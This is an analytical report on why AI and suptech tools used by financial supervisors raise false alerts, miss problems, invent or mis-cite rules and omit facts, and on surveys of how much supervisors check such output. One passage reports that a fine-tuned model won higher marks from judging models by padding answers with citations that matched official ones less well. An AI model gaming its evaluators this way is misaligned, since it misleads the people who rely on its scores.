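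Part of the difference may come from the mix of training cases rather than the quality of the labels. About one in six borrowers was bad in the inspectors' data, compared with one in 20 in the banks' data. A model trained on a larger share of bad cases tends to raise more alerts at the same threshold. Antunes also compared the models across thresholds and found that the one trained on inspectors' findings was still better, but cautions that the small number of bad borrowers weakens this comparison.

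Inspectors' labels can also miss bad loans. Inspectors choose which borrowers to examine using measures such as the ratio of the cash a lender received from a borrower over six months to the cash it expected. A borrower who makes every payment with money from another lender has a normal ratio, so inspectors may never examine them. Antunes also chose the 26 indicators from inspectors' experience and treated the inspectors' findings at the test bank as the correct answers, so the test could not reveal a type of bad loan that inspectors habitually overlook.

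Antunes recognises that this could favour the model trained on inspectors' findings, but replies that the inspectors follow objective rules that leave little room for discretion. That is a good answer for loans that are openly more than 90 days overdue. But inspectors need more judgement to recognise a loan that a bank has kept artificially up to date, and supervisors have most to gain from a tool in these cases.

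The training data also left out borderline cases. Antunes counted borrowers with the three best grades as good and those with the three worst as bad, so neither model had examples from the grades in between. A tool in routine use has to score those borrowers too, and it is likely to make many of its mistakes on them.

### Unusual but lawful behaviour

The high earners in the payroll pilot had done nothing wrong, and their lenders had reported them correctly. Whole banks can also stand out for innocent reasons. *The Disciplining Effect of Bank Supervision* (Degryse, Huylebroek and Van Doornik, 2025) describes an early-warning application, separate from ADAM, that the Central Bank of Brazil has used since late 2010. It compares each institution's figures with its past figures, with those of similar institutions, and with other parts of its own reports. To protect confidentiality, the paper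 illustrates the application with hypothetical alerts. The table pairs these alerts with explanations that a supervisor might find on investigation.

| Comparison | Hypothetical alert | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| With its own past | The capital buffer falls sharply but stays above the legal minimum | The bank paid a planned dividend |
| With similar institutions | Profits fall while those of its peers do not | The bank is paying for a new computer system |
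| Within its own reports | Deposits at the branches do not add up to the total for the whole bank | Two systems closed their books at different times |

Whether these alerts are false again depends on what the tool is for. A planned dividend does reduce capital, so an alert about it may be correct but uninformative. Comparisons with peers also depend on which peers are chosen. A lender that specialises in farm loans will look unusual next to ordinary banks after every harvest, but if only five lenders do similar business, they may be too few to establish what is normal.

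Between 2010 and 2022, the application led to supervisory action at 204 of the 1,285 institutions in the study. About 60% of the concerns involved breaches of the rules, and the rest inconsistent reporting. These figures count the concerns supervisors raised with an institution, so they do not show what share of signals proved false.

Many lawful patterns in payment data resemble crime. Boeddu and colleagues mention a regulator that uses AI to identify mule accounts, which people use to transfer illicit funds for others, and to assess how well regulated institutions deal with them. Money typically enters a mule account and leaves soon afterwards, but the same happens in the account of a student who collects rent from flatmates and passes it on to the landlord. If the tool flags such accounts, a bank with thousands of student customers could appear to have a serious mule problem when it has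 none. Supervisors should therefore allow for differences in banks' customers before comparing their numbers of suspicious accounts.

Tools that look for insider dealing can also raise false alerts because trading data do not show what an investor knew. The pension fund's lawful sale, described earlier, could look the same in the data as a sale based on inside information. Investigators need other evidence, such as messages and phone records, to tell the two apart.

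### Drift after a shock or a rule change

A tool can also become less accurate when the data, or the behaviour behind them, change after training, which is called drift. For example, a government might let borrowers postpone their loan payments for six months after a flood. If lenders leave the expected payments unchanged in their reports, the ratio of cash received to cash expected will fall sharply even for financially sound borrowers who take up the offer, and a model that relies on this ratio will raise many false alerts. If lenders remove the postponed payments from the expected total, borrowers who could not have paid will look no worse than anyone else, and the model will not flag them.

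A rule change can alter which loans a model should flag. The inspectors in Antunes' experiment concentrated on losses that had already occurred. Under an accounting standard that bases provisions on expected losses, such as IFRS 9, a loan may need a larger provision before the borrower has missed a payment. A model trained on those inspectors' labels would classify many such loans as sound. The authority could retrain it, but inspectors would first have to examine and label enough loans under the new rule.

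Supervision itself can cause drift. Degryse and colleagues found that banks reported about 20% more problem loans after supervisors acted on a signal from the early-warning application. Other banks in the same municipality also changed their risk reporting, although supervisors had not contacted them. A tool that compares each bank with its own past could treat these changes as a sudden deterioration and raise a false alert, even if the loans were no worse and the bank had only become more candid about them. Supervisors who know about the earlier contact can recognise the cause, but a model can account for it only if its data record what supervisors did.

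Retraining on recent data may help with all these forms of drift. But when a problem becomes rarer, precision falls, as it did with the European Banking Authority's model, and retraining cannot reverse that.

### Problems that the training data did not contain

Even if conditions stay the same, a classifier may meet a kind of problem for which it has no examples. Prenio considers it especially important to explain this limit to users when a tool is meant to replace a step in the supervisory process, since staff may then stop doing the check that would have found the problem. The model for small European banks described earlier missed distress that arose from poor governance, which its data did not capture. More data of the same kind would not have helped much, because a badly managed bank can report good figures until shortly before it gets into trouble.

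A tool may also be trained on few examples of the cases it will judge. Antunes trained both models on loans of more than 200,000 reais but tested them on borrowers who owed as little as 10,000. Small borrowers may get into difficulty in different ways from large ones, which could explain some of the errors at the test bank.

Gaps in the training data can cause false alerts as well as missed cases. In one form of evergreening that Antunes describes, the lender sets the first instalments below the interest due and leaves most of the repayment until far in the future. A loan to plant an orchard might legitimately have the same schedule, because the trees earn nothing in their early years. If the inspectors' files contained many evergreened loans and no orchard loans, a classifier trained on them would be likely to flag the orchard loan.

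Anomaly detectors need no examples of the problem, so they can find a new type of fraud, but only if it produces unusual values in the fields they examine. A lender that invented borrowers with average incomes, ordinary interest rates and typical loan terms could escape detection in the payroll pilot, because the fake loans would resemble millions of real ones. Masunda and colleagues suggest several other methods that might catch such "ghost loans", but any method restricted to the same four fields would have the same difficulty. They also propose models that look for inconsistencies over time, especially in outstanding debt. These would have a better chance if the lender had taken less care in inventing a repayment history.

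## How tools that read and write text go wrong

Supervisors also use software to read board minutes, prospectuses, auditors' reports and other text. Older tools search for particular words or sort passages into categories, and they make mistakes mainly when a word has several meanings or a document has an unfamiliar layout. Generative models, which write assessments in their own words, can invent facts, cite the wrong rule or leave out something important without sounding any less confident.

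### Keyword tools and text classifiers

A keyword tool flags passages that contain words or phrases from a list. A text classifier works like the loan classifiers described earlier, but learns which words tend to accompany a problem. Suppose a keyword tool meant to detect conflict on a bank's board has "dispute" on its list. It will flag "The board discussed the dispute with the landlord", which is a false alert. It will miss "Two directors left before the vote", which is more worrying but contains none of the listed words.

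The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) experimented with word counts shortly after the financial crisis began. *The Role of Big Data, Machine Learning, and AI in Assessing Risks* (Bauguess, 2017), a speech by the agency's acting chief economist at the time, describes one of the first tests. Staff counted mentions of credit default swaps, contracts that pay out if a borrower defaults, in companies' filings to see whether the counts could have given early warning of the crisis. Three banks first mentioned the contracts in their annual reports in 1998, and more than 100 companies had done so by 2004. The big increase came only in 2009, too late to give warning, and an earlier one would have helped only if somebody had known to look for it.

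The SEC then turned to methods that do not need a predefined list of topics. By 2017 it was using a two-stage model on the filings of investment advisers. The first stage counted words with negative connotations in finance and used topic modelling, which finds groups of words that tend to occur together and measures how much of each filing concerns each group. The second stage combined these results with the outcomes of past examinations to predict which advisers posed unusual risks. In tests on past data, the model was five times better than random at finding language that could merit a referral to the enforcement division.

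Even with that result, a large majority of the alerts could have been false. If "five times better" means that the flagged filings contained five times as many real cases as a random selection of the same size, then at a base rate of 2%, only 10% of the flagged filings would be real cases. Bauguess reports no base rate but acknowledges that the model raised false alarms and that a high score often had an innocent explanation. For example, an adviser's filing might contain many negative words because its lawyers write unusually thorough risk warnings. A firm with something to hide may instead say less. SEC researchers found that companies facing enforcement action over their financial reporting devoted less of their disclosures to discussing performance.

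### The board-minutes analyser

The 2024 study by Prenio describes a tool that one authority built to analyse the minutes of board meetings, for supervisors to use when reviewing the culture and behaviour of boards. The developers trained it on only two and a half years of minutes from a few institutions, which used different formats. The local language made the task harder because the same word can have different meanings, and the developers struggled to specify accurate keywords. The tool failed to capture the main ideas of the minutes.

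The small sample and the varied formats probably made each other worse. A board that meets monthly produces 30 sets of minutes in two and a half years, and few of these are likely to record a serious governance failure. One bank's minutes may report who argued for what, while another's list only the decisions. A tool trained to recognise disagreement from the first bank's minutes will detect little disagreement in the second's, even if the second board argues more.

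Supervisors could not run the tool themselves. They had to take the minutes to a central data analytics unit outside the supervision department, which ran the analysis and returned the results. Prenio treats this as a separate reason why the tool did not become part of routine supervision. It may also have made errors harder to correct, since a supervisor who doubted a result could not change a keyword and try again. The study gives no error rates, so it is unclear whether false alerts or missed cases were the bigger problem.

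A later paper, Prenio (2025), *Starting with the basics*, reports that an authority is trying the same task with a large language model. The planned application will estimate how far each director dominates the discussion, map the topics and the range of opinions, and assess the institution's reputational risk. A language model uses the surrounding words to interpret an ambiguous one and handles varied formats much better, so it should avoid the earlier tool's worst difficulties. But minutes are a summary, so if a company secretary attributes most points to the chair, the chair will seem dominant even if the model interprets the text correctly.

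### Social-media monitoring and uninformative signals

A few authorities told Prenio about tools that measure public sentiment towards financial institutions on social media, where posts could provide clues about a firm's finances or its treatment of customers. Such tools are easy to build, but supervisors have seldom made them part of their work. Supervisors have not traditionally used social media as a source, so monitoring it adds a process that they may regard as "nice to have" but not important.

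Suppose a bank's app fails on payday and thousands of customers complain. A tool that tracks customer sentiment correctly reports a sharp fall, but the bank has already told its supervisor about the failure. The next month, the tool raises another alert because customers are angry about a branch closure, which the supervisor has no power to prevent. Both alerts are correct but of no use to the supervisor, and a tool that measured sentiment perfectly would still raise them. A more useful tool might compare complaints with the bank's incident reports and raise an alert only when customers describe a failure the bank has not reported.

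Access to data is a separate problem because some platforms no longer allow screen scraping, the automatic copying of posts from web pages. One authority blamed data and technical issues when its tool did not come into regular use. A tool can miss problems when it loses access to posts, but restoring access would not make an alert about a known app failure more useful.

Supervisors have more readily adopted text tools that speed up work they already do. Prenio found that supervisors of investment funds at one authority use a document analyser every day that flags which of the firms' submissions need further review.

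### How a language model reaches an assessment

A large language model writes one word or part of a word at a time. At each step it calculates how likely each possible continuation is, given its instructions, the document and what it has written so far, and selects one. Training makes true statements likely in many contexts, but this basic procedure has no separate step that compares the finished sentence with the document or the law, so the model can cite the wrong article of a law in a sentence as fluent as a correct one.

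The same procedure lets the model take account of a whole passage, which often makes it far more accurate than a word count. *A Four-Axis Trustworthiness Benchmark for LLM-as-Judge in Principle-Based Regulation* (Sarkar, 2026) compared how well the two methods judged whether invented cryptoasset advertisements met two principles of the UK's Financial Conduct Authority. Keyword counting was right 52% of the time on whether an advertisement was "fair, clear and not misleading", and 54% on whether it was consistent with good outcomes for customers, barely better than tossing a coin. The language model was right 96% and 74% of the time, respectively. A word count cannot detect an advertisement that contains every required warning and still misleads, although a firm can also fool a language model by inserting the right phrases. The test used only about 40 advertisements for each principle, and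 the model that judged them had also written them.

*LLM-Based Examination of Eligibility Criteria from Securities Prospectuses* (Hamotskyi, Gautam and Hänig, 2026) describes a test, for Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, of a way to check whether securities qualify as collateral for central bank loans. This task is part of monetary policy, not supervision, but supervisors also have to compare prospectuses with rules. A security had to meet six criteria, such as repayment in full at maturity. The language model extracted the relevant terms and judged whether they met the criteria, and ordinary code combined the results into a decision. The test used 145 real German prospectuses, and two people had independently annotated most of them.

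| Tool | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier text classifier | 60% | 70% | 76% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82% | 90% | 80% |
| Command-R | 84% | 91% | 82% |

Precision here is the share of accepted securities that were eligible, and recall is the share of eligible securities that the tool accepted, so an alert is a rejection. The language models wrongly rejected 18% to 20% of eligible securities, and about one in ten of the securities they accepted was ineligible. About 71% of the annotated documents described eligible securities, so a tool that accepted everything would have been right about 71% of the time, more often than the earlier classifier was.

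Many of the false alerts arise because a mistake on any one of the six criteria leads to rejection. A tool that judged each criterion correctly 97% of the time would wrongly reject about one eligible security in six if its mistakes were independent. Both language models date from 2024, and much stronger ones are now available.

### Invented content and confident wording

Language models do much worse when they have to answer regulatory questions from memory. For *FinRegQA-EU*, Rakhmasari, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 2,138 questions about EU financial rules that the European Banking Authority and the European Securities and Markets Authority had officially answered. Two open models, Llama 3.3 70B and Apertus 70B, answered them without access to the rules. Three other language models then compared each answer with the official one and scored it from 1 to 5. Average scores ranged from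 1.9 to 2.4 for accuracy, but from 4.1 to 4.6 for staying on topic. A supervisor who judged these answers by whether they addressed the question would have trusted too many of them.

Rakhmasari and colleagues also trained a much smaller model in several ways. The version with the best overall marks gave about five citations per answer, while the other main versions gave fewer than two. But when a simple program compared its citations with those in the official answers, this version matched them less well than any other, including the model before training. The comparison is strict, because it counts a relevant article as wrong if the official answer does not mention it. Still, the match should have improved if many of the extra citations had been right. The judging models apparently gave higher marks to answers with long lists of references, and a busy human reviewer could easily mistake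 such lists for careful work too.

A model's stated confidence is also an unreliable guide to its accuracy. In Sarkar's test, the language model's confidence scores differed from its actual accuracy by an average of 22 to 27 percentage points. Adjusting the scores using 20 labelled examples reduced the gap to between 4 and 10 points.

Authorities cannot adjust the wording of a paragraph so easily. Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, asked six leading models whether anyone had already studied each of 40 research questions that were in fact new. When GPT-6 Astra had to answer yes or no, it correctly judged 98% of the questions to be unstudied, but it said so plainly in only 8% of its ordinary answers. A reader who relies on the tone of an answer will misjudge how likely it is to be right, whether the wording is too hesitant, as it was here, or too confident.

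### Retrieval with citations

Several authorities are developing chatbots that look up the rules before answering. The method, called retrieval-augmented generation, usually works as follows:

1. Software divides the regulations into passages and stores a numerical representation of each one's meaning.
2. When a supervisor asks a question, the software finds the passages whose representations are closest to that of the question.
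3. It gives these passages to the language model together with the question.
4. The model writes an answer and cites the passages.

Prenio's 2025 paper describes a chatbot that cites the documents behind each answer and can compare regulations. Another authority is adding a dictionary of acronyms, a ranking of passages by meaning and restrictions on the output to reduce the risk of invented content. GFTN's *GenAI in Action*, a summary of a conference session, reports that the Bundesbank's RegBot also cites its sources. It also reports that tests of three uses at the Reserve Bank of Australia showed that generative AI may not yet be reliable for all supervisory tasks.

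Retrieval makes a model less likely to invent an article or rely on an outdated rule, provided the authority keeps its collection up to date. Supervisors can also read the cited passage, but the citation does not show how the model got from that passage to its answer. Prenio therefore goes too far in writing that citations eliminate the "black-box" problem of other chatbots.

The answer can still be wrong if the search misses the relevant passage. Aarab (2025), in *LLM-based IR-system for Bank Supervisors*, tested a tool that searches about 7,000 findings from past investigations of banks' internal risk models. It is meant to help the European Central Bank's supervisors treat similar problems at different banks consistently. The final version scored 0.92 on a measure that would equal 1 if the first result were always relevant. For example, a tool would score 0.92 if the first relevant finding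 came top in 84% of searches and second in the rest. But labelling every finding would have cost too much, so the test mixed a few findings known to be relevant with random samples of the others. This was probably easier than searching the whole database.

Even when the search succeeds, the passage it finds may not support the answer. Suppose a rule exempts small banks from filing a report if they have the supervisor's prior approval. A chatbot could cite the correct article but say that small banks are exempt, without mentioning that they need approval.

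Models that research the open web often cite pages that do not support their claims. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested 14 models on 130 research questions. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a relevant page, but the cited page supported only 39% to 77% of the claims, depending on the model. When the limit on searches and other tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. A chatbot with a small, well-kept library of regulations may do better, but each of its claims still needs to be checked against its source.

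Newer models still overstate what their sources contain, though they can often find the mistake when prompted to check. Zyskind's test produced 43 claims that an existing paper had answered all or nearly all of a question, and 34 of them were wrong. When the models checked the cited papers separately, they rejected 31 of the 34. On a larger set of constructed questions, they rejected 120 of 138 wrong claims and kept 230 of 245 correct ones. An authority could therefore have the software compare every claim with its cited passage before a supervisor sees the answer.

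### Why omissions are harder to catch

This kind of check can only examine claims that appear in the text, so it misses omissions. If a summary leaves out a problem, the tool raises no alert about it and the reviewer has no suspicious sentence to look up.

Prenio describes a tool that one authority uses to process long annual reports from payment firms, in which external auditors assess the firms' compliance. The reports come in formats ranging from scanned pages to slides. The tool extracts the text, summarises it by topic and classifies each firm's level of compliance. Supervisors use the results to identify firms for examination or enforcement action. If a summary left out an auditor's remark that a firm had mixed customers' money with its own, the firm could wrongly appear compliant even though every sentence in the summary was true.

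Software is poor at detecting missing information. In *COVERAGE-TRACE*, Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) tested a method on meeting summaries, which resemble board minutes. The method changes a fact in the source and measures how strongly the summary depends on that fact. On 80 pairs of summaries, one with the fact and one without, it scored only 0.59 to 0.62 after an adjustment for harmless rewording, where 0.5 is chance. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) found a similar weakness in language models that reviewed answer keys for vocabulary exercises. The models caught 71% to 86% of the wrong entries that researchers had added, but only 10% to 15% of the correct entries they had removed.

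The most detailed evidence comes from medicine, where doctors use AI to write notes of consultations. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) gave language models a transcript and two versions of a note, one of them flawed, and had them score each version. The models gave the flawed note the lower score in 79% to 94% of cases when the flaw was an added or altered statement, but in only 50% to 63% when it was an omission, where chance would give 50%. Rewording the instructions or combining several verdicts did not make the models usable for detecting omissions.

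Listing the facts in the transcript first and then looking for each one in the note helped, but two versions of this method still missed most omissions. One flagged 37% of the notes with omissions and 6% of the complete ones, and the other flagged 25% and 3%.

People may not share this weakness. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors caught omissions about as often as factual errors. But a supervisor who reads only the summary is unlikely to notice what it leaves out.

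Where the rules prescribe a document's contents, as they do for banks' recovery plans, an authority can give the software a list of required items to look for. The authority cannot list in advance every objection a director might raise at a board meeting, so the software would have to compile that list from the minutes. If it missed an objection, the later check would not look for it.

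## What surveys of supervisors show about errors and human checking

Eight surveys and interview studies published between 2018 and 2026 cover financial authorities' use of suptech or AI. Their main findings do not include a false-alert rate for the tools in use, the share of output that staff check, or the number of authorities that require a staff member to approve an output before acting on it.

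The studies cannot establish how much checking supervisors do, but they provide evidence about what authorities think of human review, how they judge a tool's success and how much they worry about inaccurate output. Some of these figures are easy to mistake for error rates, so it matters who answered and what they were asked.

### Agreement that a person should check

The oldest study, *Innovative technology in financial supervision (suptech)* (Broeders and Prenio, 2018), contains the most direct statement about human review. Broeders and Prenio drew on interviews with 12 financial authorities and six other organisations, mainly consultancies, technology companies and international organisations. They warn that tools may produce both false positives and false negatives, and report that all the authorities agreed that a human supervisor would need to evaluate the output before any follow-up.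 They consider human expertise indispensable because supervisors have to make sense of results from models whose workings are hard to see, and decide what to do about any possible problem a tool finds.

This is good evidence that early users supported the principle, but much weaker evidence of what they did in practice, because many of the tools were not yet in routine use. For example, Singapore's tool for analysing suspicious transaction reports was due to start at the end of 2018, and the Dutch central bank was still researching a detector of unusual payment flows.

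The agreement also leaves open what counts as evaluating an output. Suppose one authority's tool raises 1,000 alerts a month and an analyst looks at each for 30 seconds, which takes about 8 hours in total. Another authority's tool raises 100 alerts a month, and staff spend two hours on each of the 20 with the highest scores, or 40 hours in total, and close the rest unread. Both authorities could truthfully say that a person evaluates alerts before the authority acts.

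Later studies repeat this principle but do not measure how supervisors apply it. *Suptech tools for prudential supervision and their use during the pandemic*, the 2021 review of 71 tools in 20 jurisdictions, concludes that output should support supervisory judgment, not replace it. The review found that more than half the tools mainly analysed qualitative material, so checking their output will often mean going back to the source document. Because the review counted tools rather than authorities, an authority with ten tools could influence the results more than an authority with one.

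In 2025, Boeddu and colleagues surveyed 27 authorities in emerging and developing economies for the World Bank, 17 of them in Africa. They also interviewed several of these authorities and a few in advanced economies. Several authorities stressed that supervisors should keep the final say over decisions made with AI and be able to explain them. When the survey asked which three aspects of AI governance mattered most to each authority, 25 chose a clear governance and risk management framework, 17 chose transparency and accountability in AI decision-making, and 12 chose regular risk assessments and audits of AI models. Authorities that chose accountability may well have had human approval in mind, but their answers do not show whether they require it.

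Written rules would be better evidence of human checking, but only seven of the 27 authorities had a formal policy on their own use of AI. Most of the others expected to adopt one within a year. The published figures do not show how many of the seven policies require staff to approve AI output.

European supervisors of banks' defences against money laundering have also reported difficulty establishing who is accountable for the use of AI and machine-learning tools. Regulation Tomorrow's *EBA report on the use of AML/CFT SupTech tools* (2025), a law firm's summary, describes a European Banking Authority survey from November 2024 that drew replies from 31 authorities in 25 EU member states and three authorities outside the EU. The summary lists this difficulty as one factor that left authorities poorly prepared, but does not give the number affected. If nobody has settled who answers for a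 tool's output, a reviewer may reasonably assume that somebody else has checked it.

For S&P Global, Fernández, Charnay and colleagues interviewed officials at six supervisory authorities and one international financial institution between December 2025 and March 2026. They describe an approach in which AI supports decisions and human examiners still keep the final judgment. Together, the studies show clearly that authorities want a person to make the decision, but much less clearly how closely that person examines the output first.

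### What authorities count as success

An authority that measured false alerts would probably use the result to judge whether a tool was working. Prenio's 2024 study asked about such judgments. In February and March 2024, 32 authorities answered a survey of the Informal Suptech Network, a group that the Bank for International Settlements' Financial Stability Institute set up to share experience. Twenty-three of them, or 72%, assessed whether they had deployed their tools successfully. (Prenio's text gives the share as "more than a third", but the chart shows 72%, which fits the other results better.)

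Almost all the authorities that assessed their tools looked at how much staff used them. About half considered whether the intended users knew about the tool, and more than a third looked at the time it saved. Only a small minority counted the supervisory problems it found. All 23 reported at least one successful tool.

Usage is a poor guide to how many of a tool's alerts are false. If a tool raises 50 alerts a month and staff open all of them, it scores perfectly on usage even if 45 are false. A tool that raises only two alerts a month, both correct and important, could look like a failure. Usage may eventually fall if staff lose patience with false alerts, but it may not if managers require them to use the tool.

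Even the number of problems a tool found would not be enough to calculate its precision, because the tool could find the same five problems with ten alerts or 500.

Prenio explains that most deployed tools are meant to make supervision more efficient, not more effective. This is a fair defence of authorities that do not count problems found. A tool that charts mortgage lending or collects banks' reports may raise no alerts, so time saved is a sensible measure of its success.

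The defence is less convincing for tools that assess financial risk, which are often the ones supervisors depend on most. Seventeen of the 32 authorities (53%) had at least one tool that was critical to supervision. Almost all respondents took "critical" to mean that staff could not carry out all or part of a process without the tool. Nearly two thirds of those 17 authorities had a critical tool for assessing financial risk. A missed problem or a long run of false alerts could do considerable harm in this work, and supervisors could not detect either from a tool's usage.

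A critical tool does not necessarily make decisions by itself. Staff may need the tool's list of suspicious loans to start a review but still examine every loan on it. They may also accept the list without checking it because they have no other way to do the work. The 53% figure covers both situations, so it does not measure how much staff check the tools' results.

Almost all the authorities trained staff when they introduced a tool, and some mentioned collecting feedback from users. Either could help supervisors deal with errors, especially if the feedback recorded which alerts they had rejected and why. But the training could also cover only how to operate the software, and the feedback only its menus.

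Reported time savings may leave out the time that people spend on checking. Broeders and Prenio mention an authority that estimated an 80% reduction in costs from a tool for detecting money laundering. Fernández and colleagues report that a tool at Italy's securities regulator cut the analysis of environmental claims in green bond documents from four hours to ten minutes. If staff then needed an hour to check the result, the time saved would be about 71% rather than 96%. That would still be a large improvement, but a manager who planned for 96% would leave far too little time for checking.

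### Concern about inaccurate output

Prenio's 2025 survey addressed errors more directly, though it covered only generative AI. Forty-two authorities in the same network responded between January and March 2025, split almost equally between advanced and emerging economies. Thirty-two were experimenting with, developing or using generative AI for supervision, but only 12 of them had reached the stage of using it. They most often cited inaccurate information and user acceptance as difficulties in making generative AI part of supervisory processes.

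Prenio points out that user acceptance and inaccuracy are connected, since supervisors are unlikely to accept a tool that gives them wrong information. But supervisors may also reject an accurate tool because they cannot explain its conclusions to a bank. Neither the number of authorities that mention user acceptance nor the number that mention inaccuracy shows how often the tools are wrong.

Some respondents to the same survey expected generative AI to provide *more* accurate information. Prenio suggests that authorities may worry less about invented content when a tool only provides supplementary information than when a process depends on it. A simpler explanation is that a chatbot that sometimes invents a rule may still be more accurate than a new supervisor who searches thousands of pages by hand and overlooks the relevant one. An authority would have to test both methods on the same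 questions to know whether the chatbot is an improvement.

Most authorities that used generative AI let supervisors decide whether to use it, and only one had an application that was necessary to complete a supervisory process. This limits the harm a tool can do, because staff can work without it. But making a tool optional does not ensure that anyone checks its output, since a supervisor can choose to use a chatbot and copy its answer into a report without reviewing it.

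Boeddu and colleagues provide the clearest numbers on how concerned supervisors are. They asked the 27 authorities to rank the top five risks of using AI for supervision. A risk could score at most 135 points, which implies five points for each first place and presumably one for each fifth. The table's last column divides each risk's points by the number of authorities that ranked it.

| Risk | Authorities ranking it in their top five | Points | Average points when ranked |
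|---|---|---|---|
| Data security and privacy | 18 | 71 | 3.9 |
| Cybersecurity | 16 | 69 | 4.3 |
| Lack of transparency | 19 | 55 | 2.9 |
| Overreliance on AI, or malfunction | 13 | 42 | 3.2 |
| Dependence on outside providers | 14 | 41 | 2.9 |
| Inaccurate outputs | 14 | 37 | 2.6 |

About half the authorities ranked inaccurate outputs among their top five risks, but usually in third or fourth place. These rankings don't show how often outputs are inaccurate. Because each authority could list only five risks, the other 13 may also expect many errors but worry more about other risks, such as a leak of confidential bank data.

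The ranking also combines two risks, overreliance and malfunction. An authority reduces overreliance by getting staff to question the output, and it reduces malfunction by maintaining the software. An authority that feared only a system failure would have chosen the same answer as one that feared its inspectors were accepting alerts without reading them. The ranking therefore does not show how many of the 13 were worried about a lack of human checking.

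Ten of the 17 African authorities ranked overreliance or malfunction as a risk, compared with three of the ten authorities elsewhere. Inaccurate outputs were not among the seven leading risks in Africa, the last of which had 18 points. So of the 37 points that inaccurate outputs received in total, at most 18 came from African authorities, or about 1.1 per authority, and at least 19 came from the others, or 1.9 per authority.

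One possible explanation is that the authorities outside Africa had seen more errors, since many of them were working on more advanced uses of AI. Some experienced authorities told Boeddu and colleagues that testing and training models had taken a lot of time and not been entirely effective. But the groups are small. If two more authorities outside Africa had ranked overreliance or malfunction, their group's share would have risen from 30% to 50%, not far below the African share of 59%.

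### How much experience lies behind the answers

Only three of the 27 authorities in the World Bank survey had adopted AI to support core supervisory functions, none of them in Africa. Another 13 were at a very early stage, and ten had adopted little or no AI. Most respondents must therefore have based their answers about risk on expectations, general reading or experience with other uses of AI, such as drafting letters. Expectations are useful for planning, but they are not evidence of how often a supervisory tool raises a false alert.

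Larger surveys show similar results. The *State of SupTech Report 2025*, from the Cambridge SupTech Lab and the consultancy Digital Transformation Solutions, covers 148 authorities. According to Fernández and colleagues, 36% of them said generative AI was not yet applicable to their work, 30% were starting to explore it, 16% had pilot programmes and 16% had limited deployment. Only 2%, or about three authorities, had sustained deployment with continuous improvement.

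European anti-money-laundering supervisors had made more progress, although some of their tools may not use AI. The European Banking Authority's *SupTech can make anti-money laundering and countering the financing of terrorism supervision* (2025) reports that 47% of the tools and projects were in production, 38% were in development and 15% were in an exploratory phase. Most had begun within the previous three years. These are shares of projects, so they do not show how many of the 34 authorities had a working tool.

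The most recent survey is the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's 2026 study of AI in financial services, which included both firms and authorities. The fieldwork ran from October 2025 to January 2026, according to PYMNTS, a financial news site. Two in ten regulators reported advanced AI adoption, less than half the rate among financial firms, according to Reuters' *Global regulators trail banks in AI as Mythos raises oversight concerns* (2026).

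Adoption figures vary widely even when surveys seem to ask about much the same thing:

| Survey | Authorities | What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Bank 2025 (Boeddu and colleagues) | 27 | Staff use generative AI to some extent, in any department | 74% |
| Financial Stability Institute 2025 (Prenio) | 42 | The authority uses generative AI for supervision | 29% |
| Cambridge 2026 (Reuters) | Not given | "Advanced" adoption of any AI | about 20% |
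| State of SupTech 2025 (Fernández and colleagues) | 148 | Limited or sustained deployment of generative AI | 18% |
| State of SupTech 2025 (Fernández and colleagues) | 148 | Sustained deployment of generative AI only | 2% |

All these figures could be right. An authority whose lawyers use a chatbot to shorten letters would count towards the 74% but not the 2%. Surveys of human checking could have the same problem, because "checks its alerts" is at least as vague as "uses AI". It could mean that staff read every alert in full, look at a sample, or have the option to look.

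Some findings about authorities' abilities are similarly ambiguous. In the *State of SupTech Report 2025*, 54% of authorities said they had insufficient capability to assess or oversee AI-based tools and models. They may have meant their own tools, which would be worrying evidence about the quality of human review. But many may have been thinking of the models that banks use, since Fernández and colleagues cite the figure together with one on supervising innovation in the industry.

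In the World Bank survey, nine of the 17 African authorities ranked a lack of internal expertise to assess tools from outside vendors among their top five risks. Without such expertise, an authority will find it hard to judge whether a vendor's accuracy claims apply to its own banks. A reviewer can still reject a particular alert without understanding the software, for instance by looking up the loan.

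The Cambridge study also found that only 24% of authorities collect data on AI adoption in the industry and that 43% have no plans to start within two years, according to the Reuters story carried in The Standard as *Global regulators trail banks in AI as Mythos raises oversight concerns*. The study calls this an "empirical blind spot". The finding concerns what authorities know about AI at the firms they supervise and does not show whether they record errors in their own tools.

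### Who answers these surveys

The authorities that answer Prenio's surveys are not a random sample. He acknowledges that the Informal Suptech Network consists of the authorities most active in suptech, and offers this as a possible reason why its members more often have a suptech strategy than authorities in other studies. His surveys therefore probably overstate how many authorities worldwide use these tools. They could either understate or overstate errors, because active authorities may have better testing and better-trained reviewers, but also more ambitious tools that make more mistakes.

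Many authorities took part in more than one survey. At least eight of the 27 in the World Bank survey also answered Prenio's 2025 survey, including the central banks of Brazil, India and Malaysia. Seven of these eight were among the ten authorities outside Africa. At least six of the 12 authorities interviewed for the 2018 study also answered Prenio's survey. The overlap may be larger, because six respondents in 2025 did not name their institutions. When two surveys find concern about inaccurate output, some of that concern may come from the same authorities, counted twice.

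The State of SupTech surveys have more respondents, but the group changes from year to year. The Cambridge SupTech Lab received answers from 139 authorities in 100 countries for its 2024 report. According to the Lab's *The SupTech Pulse bi-weekly newsletter 16*, the report draws on 228 authorities over three years, which implies that 89 took part only in earlier years. Results could therefore differ between years because different authorities answered. Gambacorta and colleagues used answers from 112 authorities in the same series to study what drives adoption, so their paper should not count as a separate survey.

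The results are also uncertain because the samples are small. In the World Bank survey, 14 of 27 authorities ranked inaccurate outputs among their top risks. If those 27 were a random sample from a very large group, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 34% to 69%. On the same assumption, the range is about 46% to 62% for the survey in which 54% of 148 authorities reported insufficient capability to assess AI. These ranges account only for chance, and a larger survey would not correct for any authorities that don't take part because their tools have failed.

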